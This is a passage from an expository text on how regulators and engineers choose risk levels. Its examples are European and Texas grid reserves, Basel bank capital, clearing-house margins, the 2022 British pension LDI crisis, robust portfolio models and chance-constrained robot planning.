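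An imbalance is the gap between planned and actual power over a quarter of an hour. The operators in each region had to propose $p$. ENTSO-E's *Explanatory note to the First amendment of the Methodology* (2026) lists their proposals and the amounts involved. The table shows the reserves against shortages.

| Region | Proposed coverage | Reserve at different coverage levels (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 99.5% | 2.44 at 99%, 2.47 at 99.5%, 3.35 at 100% |
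| Baltic | 99.9% | 0.70 at any level |
| South-East (Italy, Greece, Bulgaria) | 99.99% | 3.1 at 99.9%, 4.3 at 100% |
| South-West (France, Spain, Portugal) | 99.99% | about 5.1 at 99.99%, 5.8 at 100% |
| Central | 100% | 4.3 at 99%, 10.0 at 100% |

In the Baltic region, the choice of percentile didn't affect the reserve, because the largest single failure, 700 MW, exceeded every imbalance in the data. The same was true of Nordic shortages up to the 99th percentile. But in Central Europe, where the largest failure was 3 GW, moving from the 99th to the 100th percentile more than doubled the reserve.

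The Central European operators argued that their region is too large for its neighbors to rescue. They also doubted that surpluses and shortages could always offset each other across congested borders, and noted that quarter-hour averages hide shorter peaks. The South-Western operators worried about passing their problems on to Central Europe, because their largest imbalances occur in hours of strong sunshine, when Central Europe might be unable to help. The calculation covers up to 18 months ahead, and the South-Eastern operators expected more renewable power to make imbalances in that period larger than the recorded ones.

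The Nordic operators considered coverage of 99% or less unsafe, but argued that 100% would let a few outliers inflate the reserve. The Baltic operators also wanted to avoid outliers, and they had little suitable data. Their countries had left the Russian-controlled grid and joined the continental one only in February 2025, and they based their figures on a year of data, most of it from before the switch.

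Coverage of 100% means only that the reserve would have covered the worst quarter-hour in one year of records. If two years are exchangeable, the largest imbalance across both is equally likely to fall in either year, so a reserve based on the first year's maximum would have a 50% chance of falling short at least once in the second. Such a reserve also depends on a single observation, so one freak event or recording error could change it by gigawatts.

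The newsvendor rule can be used to calculate how costly a shortage must be to justify such a reserve. Suppose reserve costs €10 per megawatt for each hour, as in the feeder example. At 99% coverage, the last megawatt is needed 1% of the time, so it is worth buying if an uncovered megawatt-hour costs at least €1,000. That threshold rises to €10,000 at 99.9% and €100,000 at 99.99%. If the last megawatt is needed in only one of the year's 35,040 quarter-hours, the threshold is about €350,000. By comparison, the British government valued a megawatt-hour of disconnected demand at £16,950. The higher thresholds could still be reasonable if a shortage might spread across the continental grid, since it would then do far more harm than the initial loss of energy. But the operators did not present a calculation of that kind.

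During the consultation, the large power company EDF asked why the regions needed different percentages and how much reserve lay between 99% and 100%. Enel, another large power company, warned that the choices could seem arbitrary without such figures, and asked for a plan for imbalances beyond the covered range. ENTSO-E responded with an expanded note with tables, and said that each region was free to choose according to its size and circumstances.

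The EU energy regulators' agency, ACER, approved all the percentages on 22 June 2026. In *Decision No 08/2026* (2026), it accepted that operators with no experience of the method had reason to be cautious. It also found that the note did not fully explain the differences between regions, and doubted that covering very high percentages was always a fair trade-off between security and cost. Operators can deal with an uncovered imbalance in other ways, such as paying customers to use less, curtailing renewable power or, as a last resort, disconnecting customers. They may also hold more reserves than the regional centers recommend if they can justify it.

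Operators could still have added reserve where they saw a particular danger if the regional figure had been lower, which weakens the case for starting at 100%. ACER asked the operators to review the percentages once they have experience with them. The review should consider whether surpluses and shortages need the same coverage, as every region had assumed.

### A one-in-ten-year rule in Texas

ERCOT also used percentiles until 2025. Its 30-minute reserve covered between 68% and 95% of past forecast errors, depending on the hour, plus an allowance for plant failures. The reserve was always enough to cover the largest single failure. In its *Review of Ancillary Services in the ERCOT Market* (December 2024), the Public Utility Commission of Texas told ERCOT to estimate the cost and risk of several reserve levels. The commission wanted the results in time to choose an "objective, data-based"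 criterion for 2027.

ERCOT introduced a probabilistic method a year before that deadline. Mago (2025) described it to the company's board in *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement*. The method uses three steps to set $R$, the combined amount of the 10-minute and 30-minute reserves, for each hour of the day in each month.

1. Take four years of forecast errors, measured six hours ahead, and of plant failures over six hours.
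2. Subtract part of the spare capacity that was usually available without being bought as reserve, called *headroom*. ERCOT counted 60% of it at night and 25% by day. The result is the net risk, $N$.
3. Simulate many combinations and raise $R$ until the event

$$R<N+\max(G,\ 3000\text{ MW})$$

has a probability of one in ten per year.

$G$ is the amount of fast reserve. The slower reserves must therefore be large enough to cover the net risk and also replace all the fast reserves after the operator uses them. The 3,000 MW is the level of remaining reserves at which ERCOT issues a *Watch*, a public warning that supply is tight. ERCOT starts disconnecting customers at about 1,500 MW.

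The one-in-ten figure has little influence on how cautious the method is. Mago reported that changing it to one in five or one in one made little difference, and neither did lowering 3,000 MW to 1,500 MW. In most hours, the need to replace the fast reserves set a fixed floor that decided the amount, as the largest failure did in the Baltic region.

The independent market monitor, a firm that watches the Texas market for the regulator, objected to the other assumptions. McDonald and Reimers (2025), in *IMM Comments on 2026 AS Methodology*, calculated on 1 August that the proposal would require 8.3 GW, of which more than 3 GW had no reliability value. Three weeks later, after adjusting their model to match ERCOT's preliminary quantities, they reduced these figures to 5.1 GW and about 2 GW. The revised memo, which ERCOT included in the board papers, shows how much each assumption adds to the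 monitor's preferred case.

| Assumption | Slower reserves, average (MW) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's case: one-in-ten chance a year of disconnecting customers | 2,126 | |
| One-in-twenty chance instead | 2,341 | 10% |
| Batteries must last four hours instead of one | 2,750 | 29% |
| Avoid a Watch instead of disconnections | 3,047 | 43% |
| Forecast errors six hours ahead instead of one | 3,338 | 57% |
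| ERCOT's proposal | 5,108 | 140% |

Halving the permitted probability adds 215 MW to the reserve, while measuring forecast errors six hours ahead instead of one adds 1,212 MW. The proposal was therefore cautious mainly because of the six-hour horizon, which a debate about whether one in ten is the right risk level would not have addressed.

The forecast horizon reflects how soon more plants can start. The monitor argued that high prices bring idle plants into service within about an hour, so the reserve only has to cover that hour. ERCOT replied that a shorter horizon would force it to order more plants to start outside the market. It had lengthened the horizon from three hours to six after the 2021 winter storm, when it also adopted a policy of avoiding Watches. In the five years before the storm, reserves were below 3,000 MW for an average of 82 hours a year. The monitor doubted that the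 larger reserves would have prevented the storm's blackouts.

The claim that about 2 GW had no value depends on the monitor's one-hour assumption. In its table for six-hour errors, the yearly chance of disconnections is still one in ten with 3.3 GW, whereas its one-hour curve is almost zero at about 3.1 GW. Under ERCOT's horizon, part of those 2 GW would therefore have some value. The monitor's stronger point was that ERCOT had made one cautious assumption after another without showing what each contributed to reliability.

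The regulator approved the method on 6 November 2025, according to ERCOT's *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements* (2025). RTO Insider's *Texas PUC Hints at Revisiting ERCOT Conservative Operations* (2025) reported that the commissioners were already considering ending the cautious policy.

### The reserves that ERCOT did not buy

On 27 July 2026, ERCOT disclosed that its model had contained several mistakes since the start of the year. ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) explains that the model had understated the uncertainty because it mishandled the forecast errors and because the optimization had faults. With the mistakes corrected and the approved assumptions unchanged, the slower reserves would have averaged about 3,700 MW more in each hour.

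If the amounts that ERCOT bought averaged close to the 5.1 GW in the monitor's revised memo, the correct requirement was about 8.8 GW. The monitor's first estimate, 8.3 GW, was much closer to this than the revised one. The monitor seems to have adjusted its model to match a faulty one. The original gap of more than 3 GW between the two models was a warning that neither side recognized. The faulty amounts also looked normal, because Mago had told the board that the 2026 reserves would be similar to those of 2025.

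For nearly seven months, Texas had run with far less reserve than its rule required, and ERCOT reported no reliability problems as a result. McDonald and Reimers (2026), in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, report that by late August ERCOT had issued no Watch and reserves had never fallen below 4 GW. The period included a severe winter storm and summer demand about 6 GW above the previous record, which Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* puts at 85.5 GW. McDonald and Reimers concluded that ERCOT's model "materially overstates system risk".

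The absence of Watches is weaker evidence than it seems, because eight months is a short time to look for a rare event. If Watches occurred independently and averaged one a year, there would be a 52% chance of seeing none in that time. If they averaged one every ten years, the chance would be 94%.

The 4 GW minimum is more informative about reserves than record demand is, because it shows that the system stayed at least 1 GW away from a Watch. If the operator forecasts a very hot day correctly, it can schedule enough plants in advance and needs little of the reserve. A large forecast error or several plant failures when little spare capacity is available would be a harder test.

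ERCOT wrote that in some periods the actual uncertainty exceeded what the purchased reserves covered, and that headroom made up the difference. A new market system introduced in December 2025 had also bought more of the 30-minute reserve in real time than planned, because it was cheap. Headroom in the first half of the year was generally higher than expected, partly because companies had built more batteries. So although ERCOT's purchase target was 3,700 MW too low, the system was not short of 3,700 MW of usable capacity, and the eight months tested the smaller target on a grid with plenty of unbought reserve.

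This supports the monitor on one important point, that ERCOT should have counted more of the headroom, but it does not show that the headroom will last. ERCOT expects the new market system to schedule plants more efficiently, leaving less spare capacity. In their 2025 memos, McDonald and Reimers also acknowledged that buying less reserve would reduce the number of plants running, and with it the headroom. That reduction did not cause trouble in 2026, but purchases were similar to those of 2025, so Texas has not yet tested a large cut.

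The comparison does count against the corrected requirement. Raising the slower reserves by 3,700 MW would have been a sharp increase over the previous year, and nothing in the first eight months suggested that the grid needed it. ERCOT could learn more by checking its model against each of the roughly 5,700 hours in that period than by waiting for a Watch. It would find out whether forecast errors, plant failures and headroom were as large as the model assumed, and whether large errors tended to coincide with low headroom.

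On 6 August, ERCOT asked the regulator for permission to keep the posted amounts for the rest of 2026 rather than raise its purchases to the corrected level. ERCOT's *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements Update* (2026) sets out one exception. From 1 September, ERCOT increased the 30-minute reserve in a limited number of hours, mostly at night, so that the slower reserves would at least match the fast ones. ERCOT thus kept the minimum for replacing fast reserves but left out, for the time being, most of what the probabilistic calculation added to it.

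### The dispute over 2027

The same assumptions are in dispute for 2027. In June, Mago (2026) told the board in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies* that ERCOT expected to keep the requirement to replace all the fast reserves. Texas has no synchronized neighbors to draw on after a large failure, and ERCOT fears that without this requirement, the reserves set by the model could cover the forecast errors but leave the fast reserves depleted. ERCOT would test shorter horizons and larger headroom credits, but it did not expect to count all the historical headroom.

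McDonald and Reimers reply that batteries provide about 95% of one kind of fast reserve and that most qualified batteries are not on duty at any given time, so the market could assign replacements within five minutes without using the slower reserves. They also dispute ERCOT's view that the national reliability standards require the slower reserves to replace all the fast ones. They accept that a floor may make sense, but would base it on the largest single failure.

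They also object to how ERCOT compared the options. It tested every proposed reserve against the same pessimistic conditions, with six-hour forecast errors and no headroom. Under those conditions, ERCOT's preferred assumptions led to 311 hours of Watch a year. Using the same conditions for every proposal is a sensible way to rank them, but these conditions are a poor forecast for a grid that had just gone eight months without a Watch.

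The two sides also disagree about whether shortages are always bad. Texas pays generators mainly for the energy they sell, so companies depend on high prices when supply is tight to recover the cost of new plants. The monitor argues that excessive reserves suppress those prices and discourage construction, which could make the grid less reliable in later years. It considers reasonable a scenario with 19.4 hours of Watch a year, 2.4 hours at the first emergency level and no expected disconnections. By contrast, ERCOT's 2026 criterion is based on avoiding even a single Watch. Mago describes the target level as fundamentally a question for the regulator. ERCOT scheduled the regulator's vote on the 2027 method for November or December 2026.

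## How banks, clearing houses and pension funds set their risk levels

Banks hold capital, much as grid operators hold reserve, to absorb outcomes worse than they planned for. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, sets standards for how much they should hold, which take effect only in countries that adopt them. For traded assets, the standards long used VaR at a tail level of 1%, or "99% VaR". In *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Committee decided to replace it with CVaR at a tail level of 2.5%, which bankers call 97.5% expected shortfall.

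### From 99% to 97.5%

If losses follow a normal distribution, lowering the percentage changes almost nothing. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, and the average of the worst 2.5% of losses is 2.34. The two measures differ more when large losses are more common. The table compares the normal distribution with two versions of Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with power-law tails.

| Distribution of losses | 99% VaR (standard deviations) | 97.5% expected shortfall (standard deviations) | Difference |
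|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 0.5% |
| Student's t, tail index 5 | 2.61 | 2.73 | 5% |
| Student's t, tail index 3 | 2.62 | 2.91 | 11% |

For a pure power law with tail index ζ, the ratio of the new measure to the old one is

$$\frac{\zeta}{\zeta-1}\times 2.5^{-1/\zeta}.$$

At 3.3, the average that Danielsson and Zhou found for US stocks, expected shortfall is 9% higher. At 2.5 it is 16% higher.

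The main reason for the change was that VaR ignores the size of the worst losses. According to the Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), this gave banks an incentive to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but carried large tail risks. Suppose a bank promises to pay €1 million if an event with a 0.9% probability occurs. Its 99% VaR is zero, because the probability of a loss is below 1%. The worst 2.5% of outcomes include the event, so the expected shortfall is 0.9/2.5 of €1 million, or €360,000.

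The Basel Committee also expected the new measure to be generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers, but this second argument is weaker. In large samples from a power law, Danielsson and Zhou's formulas imply that 97.5% expected shortfall has a smaller relative error than 99% VaR only if the tail index is above 6. At an index of 3.3, its standard error is 19% larger. Outliers also affect it more. In a sample of 250 daily losses, doubling the largest loss leaves the 99% VaR unchanged but raises the expected shortfall by 16% of that loss's original size.

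### The assumptions around the tail level

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks estimated risk from recent market conditions. The Basel Committee concluded that this left them with too little capital going into the crisis, and that their capital requirements then rose sharply during it. Its *Internal models approach* instead requires a bank to calculate what its present portfolio would lose in a repeat of the most severe 12-month period on record, using a record that goes back to at least 2007.

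Many of the prices that affect a modern portfolio have no records going back that far. The bank therefore uses a reduced set of risk factors with long histories, and scales up the result:

$$\text{ES}=\text{ES}_{\text{reduced, stress}}\times\max\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{ES}_{\text{full, current}}}{\text{ES}_{\text{reduced, current}}}\right).$$

Suppose the reduced set of risk factors gives an expected shortfall of €80 million in the worst year and €20 million now, and the full set gives €25 million now. The bank's figure is then 80 × 25/20 = €100 million, four times the €25 million for current conditions. The scaling assumes that risk from the missing factors would grow in proportion to risk from the others in a crisis.

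A bank's capital requirement also depends on how long the bank needs to get out of a position. The standard assigns each risk factor a horizon of 10 to 120 days and scales 10-day losses by the square root of time. A 40-day horizon, which applies to the credit spreads of sound companies, doubles the requirement compared with a 10-day horizon. Raising the confidence level from 97.5% to 99% would increase expected shortfall by only 14% if losses were normally distributed. In Texas, too, the forecast horizon affected the reserve more than the permitted probability of failure did.

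Another rule limits the benefit of diversification, because correlations measured in calm markets may not hold in a crisis. The bank averages two figures, one that allows for diversification between broad classes of risk and one that adds up the expected shortfall of each class. For five uncorrelated classes with normally distributed losses and an expected shortfall of €10 million each, the figures are €22 million and €50 million, so the requirement is €36 million.

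Finally, supervisors multiply the result by at least 1.5. If losses are normally distributed, a multiplier of 1.5 gives 3.5 standard deviations, which losses exceed about once in 4,400 periods. If losses have a tail index of 3, they exceed the multiplied figure about once in 420 periods. The 97.5% in the standard is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the final requirement is.

### Counting exceptions over 250 days

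Supervisors check a bank's model by counting *exceptions*, days on which the loss exceeded the model's one-day 99% VaR. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the count over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone and has a multiplier of 1.5. Five to nine exceptions put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. With ten or more, the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may forbid the bank from using the model.

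The test has little power to detect moderate errors. The table is derived from probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which are calculated assuming that exceptions are independent.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
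| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should still has a 44% chance of a green result, while an accurate model has an 11% chance of a higher multiplier. The Committee introduced the amber zone because no single cut-off keeps the chances of passing a bad model and penalising an accurate one both small. Telling 98% coverage from 99% with a 5% chance of either error would take about 1,550 trading days, or six years, and the bank's portfolio would have changed many times by then.

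The penalty for five exceptions raises the multiplier by 13%. That is about the increase needed to bring a model with 98% coverage up to 99% if losses are normally distributed. The required increase would be 23% if losses had heavier tails, with a tail index of 3.3. The Committee acknowledges that heavy tails may require larger increases.

The test also checks a different quantity from the one that determines capital. It counts large losses but ignores how far they exceed the threshold, which expected shortfall was meant to capture. Testing expected shortfall directly is harder because it isn't *elicitable*. As Yadav and Mehra explain, this means that no scoring rule reliably gives the correct forecast the best score. For individual trading desks, supervisors count exceptions at both 97.5% and 99%, which gives some information about the shape of the tail. A desk loses the right to use its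 own model after more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Thirteen years after the Committee's decision, the three largest Western banking jurisdictions have still not brought expected shortfall into their capital rules. The Committee postponed its start date from 2019 to 2022 and then to 2023.

Banks in the European Union must keep applying the older market risk rules until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2025). On 4 June 2026, the European Commission adopted temporary adjustments for the three years after that date. They include a multiplier that offsets any rise in market risk requirements until the end of 2029, according to the industry association AFME (2026). The European Parliament and the Council were still scrutinizing the adjustments in August, when the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) published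 its views on applying them. If the adjustments take effect, European banks will calculate market risk in a new way, but the multiplier will keep their total requirement close to its old level.

The European Commission's reason was competition with banks elsewhere, particularly in the United States. US regulators issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026, and the Commission objected that it departed from the Basel standard. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) pointed out that the proposal had no implementation deadline. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, gave the date of the vote as 10 December.

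The Commission expects the United Kingdom to apply the standardised approach, which uses fixed risk weights, from 2027. British banks would start using their own expected-shortfall models to calculate capital requirements in 2028.

### Margin that rises in a crisis

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays one if the other defaults. Each day it collects *variation margin* from members whose positions have lost value and passes it to those whose positions have gained. It also holds *initial margin*, collateral against the losses it could suffer while closing out a defaulting member's positions. International principles published in 2012 require initial margin to cover at least 99% of estimated future exposures.

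EU rules require clearing houses to collect enough margin to cover losses with 99.5% confidence over at least five days for privately negotiated derivatives, and generally 99% confidence over two days for exchange-traded ones. If daily losses are normal and independent, the required margins are 5.8 and 3.3 daily standard deviations. Most of the difference comes from the longer period.

Members contribute to a shared default fund, which covers losses beyond a defaulter's margin. The clearing houses that matter most internationally must be able to survive the default of the two members that would cause the largest combined loss in extreme but plausible conditions, so their budget Γ is 2. A single default can still be expensive for the other members. In September 2018, a Norwegian power trader's losses at Nasdaq Clearing exceeded his margin and cost the default fund €107 million.

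A margin set to cover losses on 99% of days depends on an estimate of current volatility. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm markets, so the one-day margin is 2.33%. If the standard deviation jumps to 4%, losses exceed that margin on 28% of days instead of 1%. The clearing house's model then raises the margin as it takes in the new data, reaching 9.3% if it adjusts fully.

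How quickly the margin rises depends on how the model weights past data. One common method updates the estimated variance each day, giving the latest squared return a weight of 3%. After ten days of stress, it would typically raise the margin to 5.2%. A model that weights the last 250 days equally would raise it only to 2.9%. Members would have to post less collateral, but the clearing house would be exposed for longer.

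In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Western markets, initial margin at clearing houses rose by roughly $300 billion, according to *Review of margining practices* (2022), a report by the Basel Committee and the international standard-setters for clearing and securities markets. Daily variation margin calls peaked at about $140 billion on 9 March, compared with an average of about $25 billion in February. Members needed this cash when many investors were already selling assets to raise money. Variation margin would have risen under any model, because it passes on losses that have already occurred. The rise in initial margin depended partly on the models, but larger positions could also have contributed.

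EU clearing houses were already using measures against this cycle. Since 2013, EU rules have required them to use at least one of three: a 25% buffer that they may use up when margins rise, a weight of at least 25% on stressed observations, or a floor based on ten years of volatility. The table shows the effect of each on the example above. Its floor rests on an assumption that markets were stressed for 5% of the ten years, and its weighted margin is an average of the calm and stressed margins.

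| Method | Margin in calm markets | Rise to the full stressed margin of 9.3% | Chance that a loss exceeds the margin when stress begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current volatility only | 2.3% | 4.0 times | 28% |
| Buffer of 25% | 2.9% | 3.2 times | 23% |
| Ten-year floor | 3.1% | 3.0 times | 22% |
| 25% weight on stress | 4.1% | 2.3 times | 15% |

The weighting works best here, but members must post 75% more collateral in calm markets. None of the three removes the cycle, because each leaves the margin well below the level needed in a stressed market. To remove it, the clearing house would have to charge 9.3% at all times, and some traders would then hedge less or trade without a clearing house.

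In January 2025, the same international bodies published ten proposals in response to the events of 2020 and later market stress. The proposals mainly concern transparency, and include tools for estimating a member's margin in a crisis and common measures of how strongly margins respond to volatility. Members can use this information to set aside cash in advance. The proposals don't set a common limit on how fast margins may rise.

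### The British pension funds' yield buffer

In September 2022, a group of funds used by British pension schemes ran out of collateral within days. Many British pension schemes have promised fixed incomes for decades ahead, and the present value of those promises rises when long-term interest rates fall. To hedge this risk, schemes invest in *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more government bonds (gilts) than the schemes' money alone would buy. When yields rise, gilt prices fall, and the funds must provide more collateral or sell gilts.

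The size parameter was the rise in yields that a fund could absorb. If a fund holds $L$ pounds of gilts for each pound of capital, and a rise of one percentage point in yields lowers their price by $D$ percent, a rise of about

$$\Delta y\approx\frac{100}{L\,D}\ \text{percentage points}$$

uses up its capital. With four pounds of gilts per pound of capital and a $D$ of 20, that is 1.25 percentage points, or 125 basis points. By choosing how much to borrow, the fund was also choosing its uncertainty set.

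Before the crisis, LDI funds typically had enough collateral for a rise of about 100 to 150 basis points. On 23 September, the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by roughly 130 to 160 basis points within a few days, depending on the starting point. The Bank of England told Parliament that the four-day rise was more than twice as large as any since 2000. Before that rise, a buffer based on those two decades of data would have looked generous.

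The funds' sales then pushed yields higher. The Bank estimated that without intervention they might have had to sell at least £50 billion of gilts in a short time, when the market normally traded about £12 billion a day. It offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts, and bought £19.3 billion. Bank researchers later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling by pension and LDI investors. Funds that sized their buffers on past yield moves had not allowed for the effect of all selling at once, much as a reserve calculation that treats plant failures as independent does not allow for one disconnection causing others.

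Most schemes had enough assets, and higher yields had reduced the present value of the pensions they owed, but they struggled to get cash to the funds in time. This was hardest for pooled funds, which had to collect money from many small schemes. A fund that can replenish its capital in a day can manage with a smaller buffer than one that needs two weeks.

In March 2023, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least about 250 basis points, on top of what they need for day-to-day movements. In April 2024, regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg, where many of the funds are based, set a minimum of 300. By the formula above, a scheme hedging with £100 million of gilts needs £25 million of capital for a 125-point buffer, £50 million for 250 points and £60 million for 300. A larger buffer makes the scheme more robust but leaves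 it less capital to invest in higher-yielding assets that are hard to sell quickly.

The new minimum would have comfortably covered the 2022 rise in yields, but it accounts only for yields, and funds with similar buffers may still reach their limits at about the same time. The larger buffer makes forced selling less likely, but it does not reduce the damage if selling begins.

### How portfolio researchers choose a radius

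No regulator sets the radius in robust portfolio models. Formulas that assume independent records fit financial returns poorly because volatile days tend to follow one another. Yadav and Mehra therefore examined data-based radii with a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive days. For their main tests on London stocks, they used fixed radii of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.010.

The study compared each radius with a *critical radius*, beyond which the tail of the recorded losses no longer affects the model's choice. The critical radius depends on the portfolio and on how the model measures distance. In the study's preferred model, which measures risk with the expectile (elicitable, unlike CVaR), the radius averaged at most 34% of the critical radius. Even so, at the largest radius and the greatest weight on risk, that weight influenced the portfolio on only 21% of the dates when the investor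 could trade, which the radius alone would not have shown.

The same radius can also give different amounts of protection in different models. If the objective puts 10% of its weight on CVaR at a 5% tail level and 90% on the average return, the radius is multiplied by 2.9. In a model based on average absolute deviations, the multiplier is 1. Before comparing results, Yadav and Mehra gave the absolute-deviation model a radius 2.8 times as large to match their expectile model.

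The way of measuring distance can even stop the radius from distinguishing among portfolios. Suppose the distance between two sets of returns is the largest change in any single stock. A radius of 0.005 then allows every stock's return to fall by half a percentage point at once. Any investor who puts all their money into stocks, without borrowing or short selling, loses exactly half a point, however they divide it. The robust term is

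$$\varepsilon\sum_i w_i=\varepsilon,$$

because the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. In the preferred model, where the distance is the sum of the changes across stocks, the penalty instead grows with the largest holding.

Yadav and Mehra found this problem in practice. With the largest-change distance, six combinations of radius and risk weight produced the same portfolio, although both settings varied by a factor of two. It earned 6.5% a year with a daily CVaR of 2.4%, a lower return and a higher risk than an equal-weight portfolio of all 90 stocks.

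Guo calibrated the radius on held-out financial records. Splitting such records at random can let the model learn from days after the test days, and the coverage guarantee then no longer holds. Guo therefore kept fitting, calibration and testing separate, and also included trading costs and shifts in the distribution.

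## How robots are given a risk limit

Robot designers often cap the probability that a whole trip will fail, a limit called a *chance constraint*. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small automated aircraft that takes a passenger from Provincetown to Bedford. The passenger accepts a 1% chance of missing the planned stops or times, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. The shortest route runs beside the storm, where a gust could push the aircraft in, so the planning software has to leave a margin between the route and the storm.

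### Dividing one limit over many steps

The software plans in steps, so it has to turn the limit for the trip into a margin at each step. If the robot's position error is normal with standard deviation σ, keeping the chance of hitting a wall at one step below δ requires a distance of $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\,\sigma$ from the wall. As with the ten cities that shared a 1% limit, the steps' shares $\delta_k$ must add up to no more than the trip's limit Δ. The rule behind this is Boole's inequality:

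$$P(\text{any failure})\ \le\ \sum_k \delta_k\ \le\ \Delta.$$

With a limit of 1% and 100 steps, an even split gives each step 0.01%.

An even split wastes most of the limit when only a few steps are dangerous. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide has a σ of 10 cm and comes near a wall in only one of its 100 steps, when it goes through a doorway. An even split gives that step 0.01%, or 0.005% for each side of the door, which requires 39 cm of clearance on each side and a doorway 138 cm wide. The other 99 steps use almost none of their 0.99%. If the doorway step gets the whole 1%, the clearance falls to 26 cm on each side and a doorway 112 cm wide is enough.

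Boole's inequality also overstates the risk because it adds up the probabilities of failure as if failures never overlapped, and a better split does not fix this. If a robot follows a wall for 100 steps with the same position error throughout, it hits the wall at every step or at none, so the true risk under the even split is 0.01% instead of 1%.

*Iterative risk allocation* automatically finds a good way to split the total risk limit among the steps of a plan. In the version described in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020), the software starts with an even split and computes the best plan. It then takes unused risk from the steps that use less than their share, divides it equally among the steps whose share constrains the plan, and plans again, repeating this until the plan stops improving. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras tested the method on a simulated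 spacecraft docking with 15 steps and a total limit of 3%. The true risk was 1.23% with the even split and 2.998% with the iterative method.

However, risk allocation reduced the cost of the docking maneuver only slightly, and it more than doubled the risk by removing the hidden safety margin that the even split had provided. A designer who switches to risk allocation should therefore reconsider the limit, because the robot will take nearly all the risk the limit allows.

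These calculations assume that errors are normally distributed. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) instead limits the worst-case collision probability over a set of distributions, again with one budget for all steps and obstacles. How the budget is split can matter far more in that setting. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of the error, the required distance from a wall is $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is the collision probability allotted to that wall. With a $\sigma$ of 10 cm, the distance is about 10 m if $\delta$ is 0.01% and about 1 m if $\delta$ is the full 1% budget.

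### Which risk measure a robot should use

A chance constraint on collisions treats a scratch and a fatal crash alike. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) accept such constraints for yes-or-no events but propose six axioms for measuring risk when costs vary. They imagine an agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The risk measure sets the deposit based on the distribution of those costs.

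| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If robot A never costs less than robot B, whatever happens, A's deposit is at least as large |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of €100 adds €100 to the deposit |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying every cost by ten multiplies the deposit by ten |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails |
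| Comonotone additivity | If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, their joint deposit equals that sum |
| Law invariance | Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit |

Many robots measure risk as the mean cost plus a multiple of the variance, which violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 and the second's is 3.44, so the robot picks the second. VaR violates subadditivity, as in the earlier example of the two loans.

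The mean, the worst case and CVaR at every tail level α satisfy all six axioms. Any other measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different tail levels. The axioms therefore support CVaR but do not help a designer choose α. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the same task.

They doubt that subadditivity suits low-level control. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its eyes on a target. It cannot do one without the other, so comparing the joint risk with two separate risks means little.

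Positive homogeneity is also open to objection, although Majumdar and Pavone consider it suitable for any robot. They justify it as a change of units, and changing the currency should not affect the decision. But if a robot truck's accidents actually become ten times as expensive and the deposit rises in proportion, the losses beyond the deposit also grow tenfold. An owner who could have paid the smaller excess may go bankrupt over the larger one and leave victims uncompensated, so the agency could reasonably ask for more than ten times the deposit.

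A robot also reassesses its risk as it moves, and the assessments can conflict. Majumdar and Pavone show that a plan's CVaR can be acceptable in every state the robot might reach next and still be unacceptable now. They avoid this by applying the measure one step at a time, so that the risk at each step includes the assessed risk of everything after it. They concede that the result is harder to interpret.

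The step-by-step measure can also be much more cautious than the CVaR of the total cost at the same tail level. Suppose a path has 100 steps whose costs are normal and independent, each with standard deviation σ. At α = 5%, the CVaR of the total cost is 21σ above its mean, because high and low costs partly cancel. The step-by-step measure is 206σ above the mean, because it treats every step as if it fell in its own worst 5%, much as Soyster's method sets every feeder to its maximum.

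### A planner with an adjustable tail level

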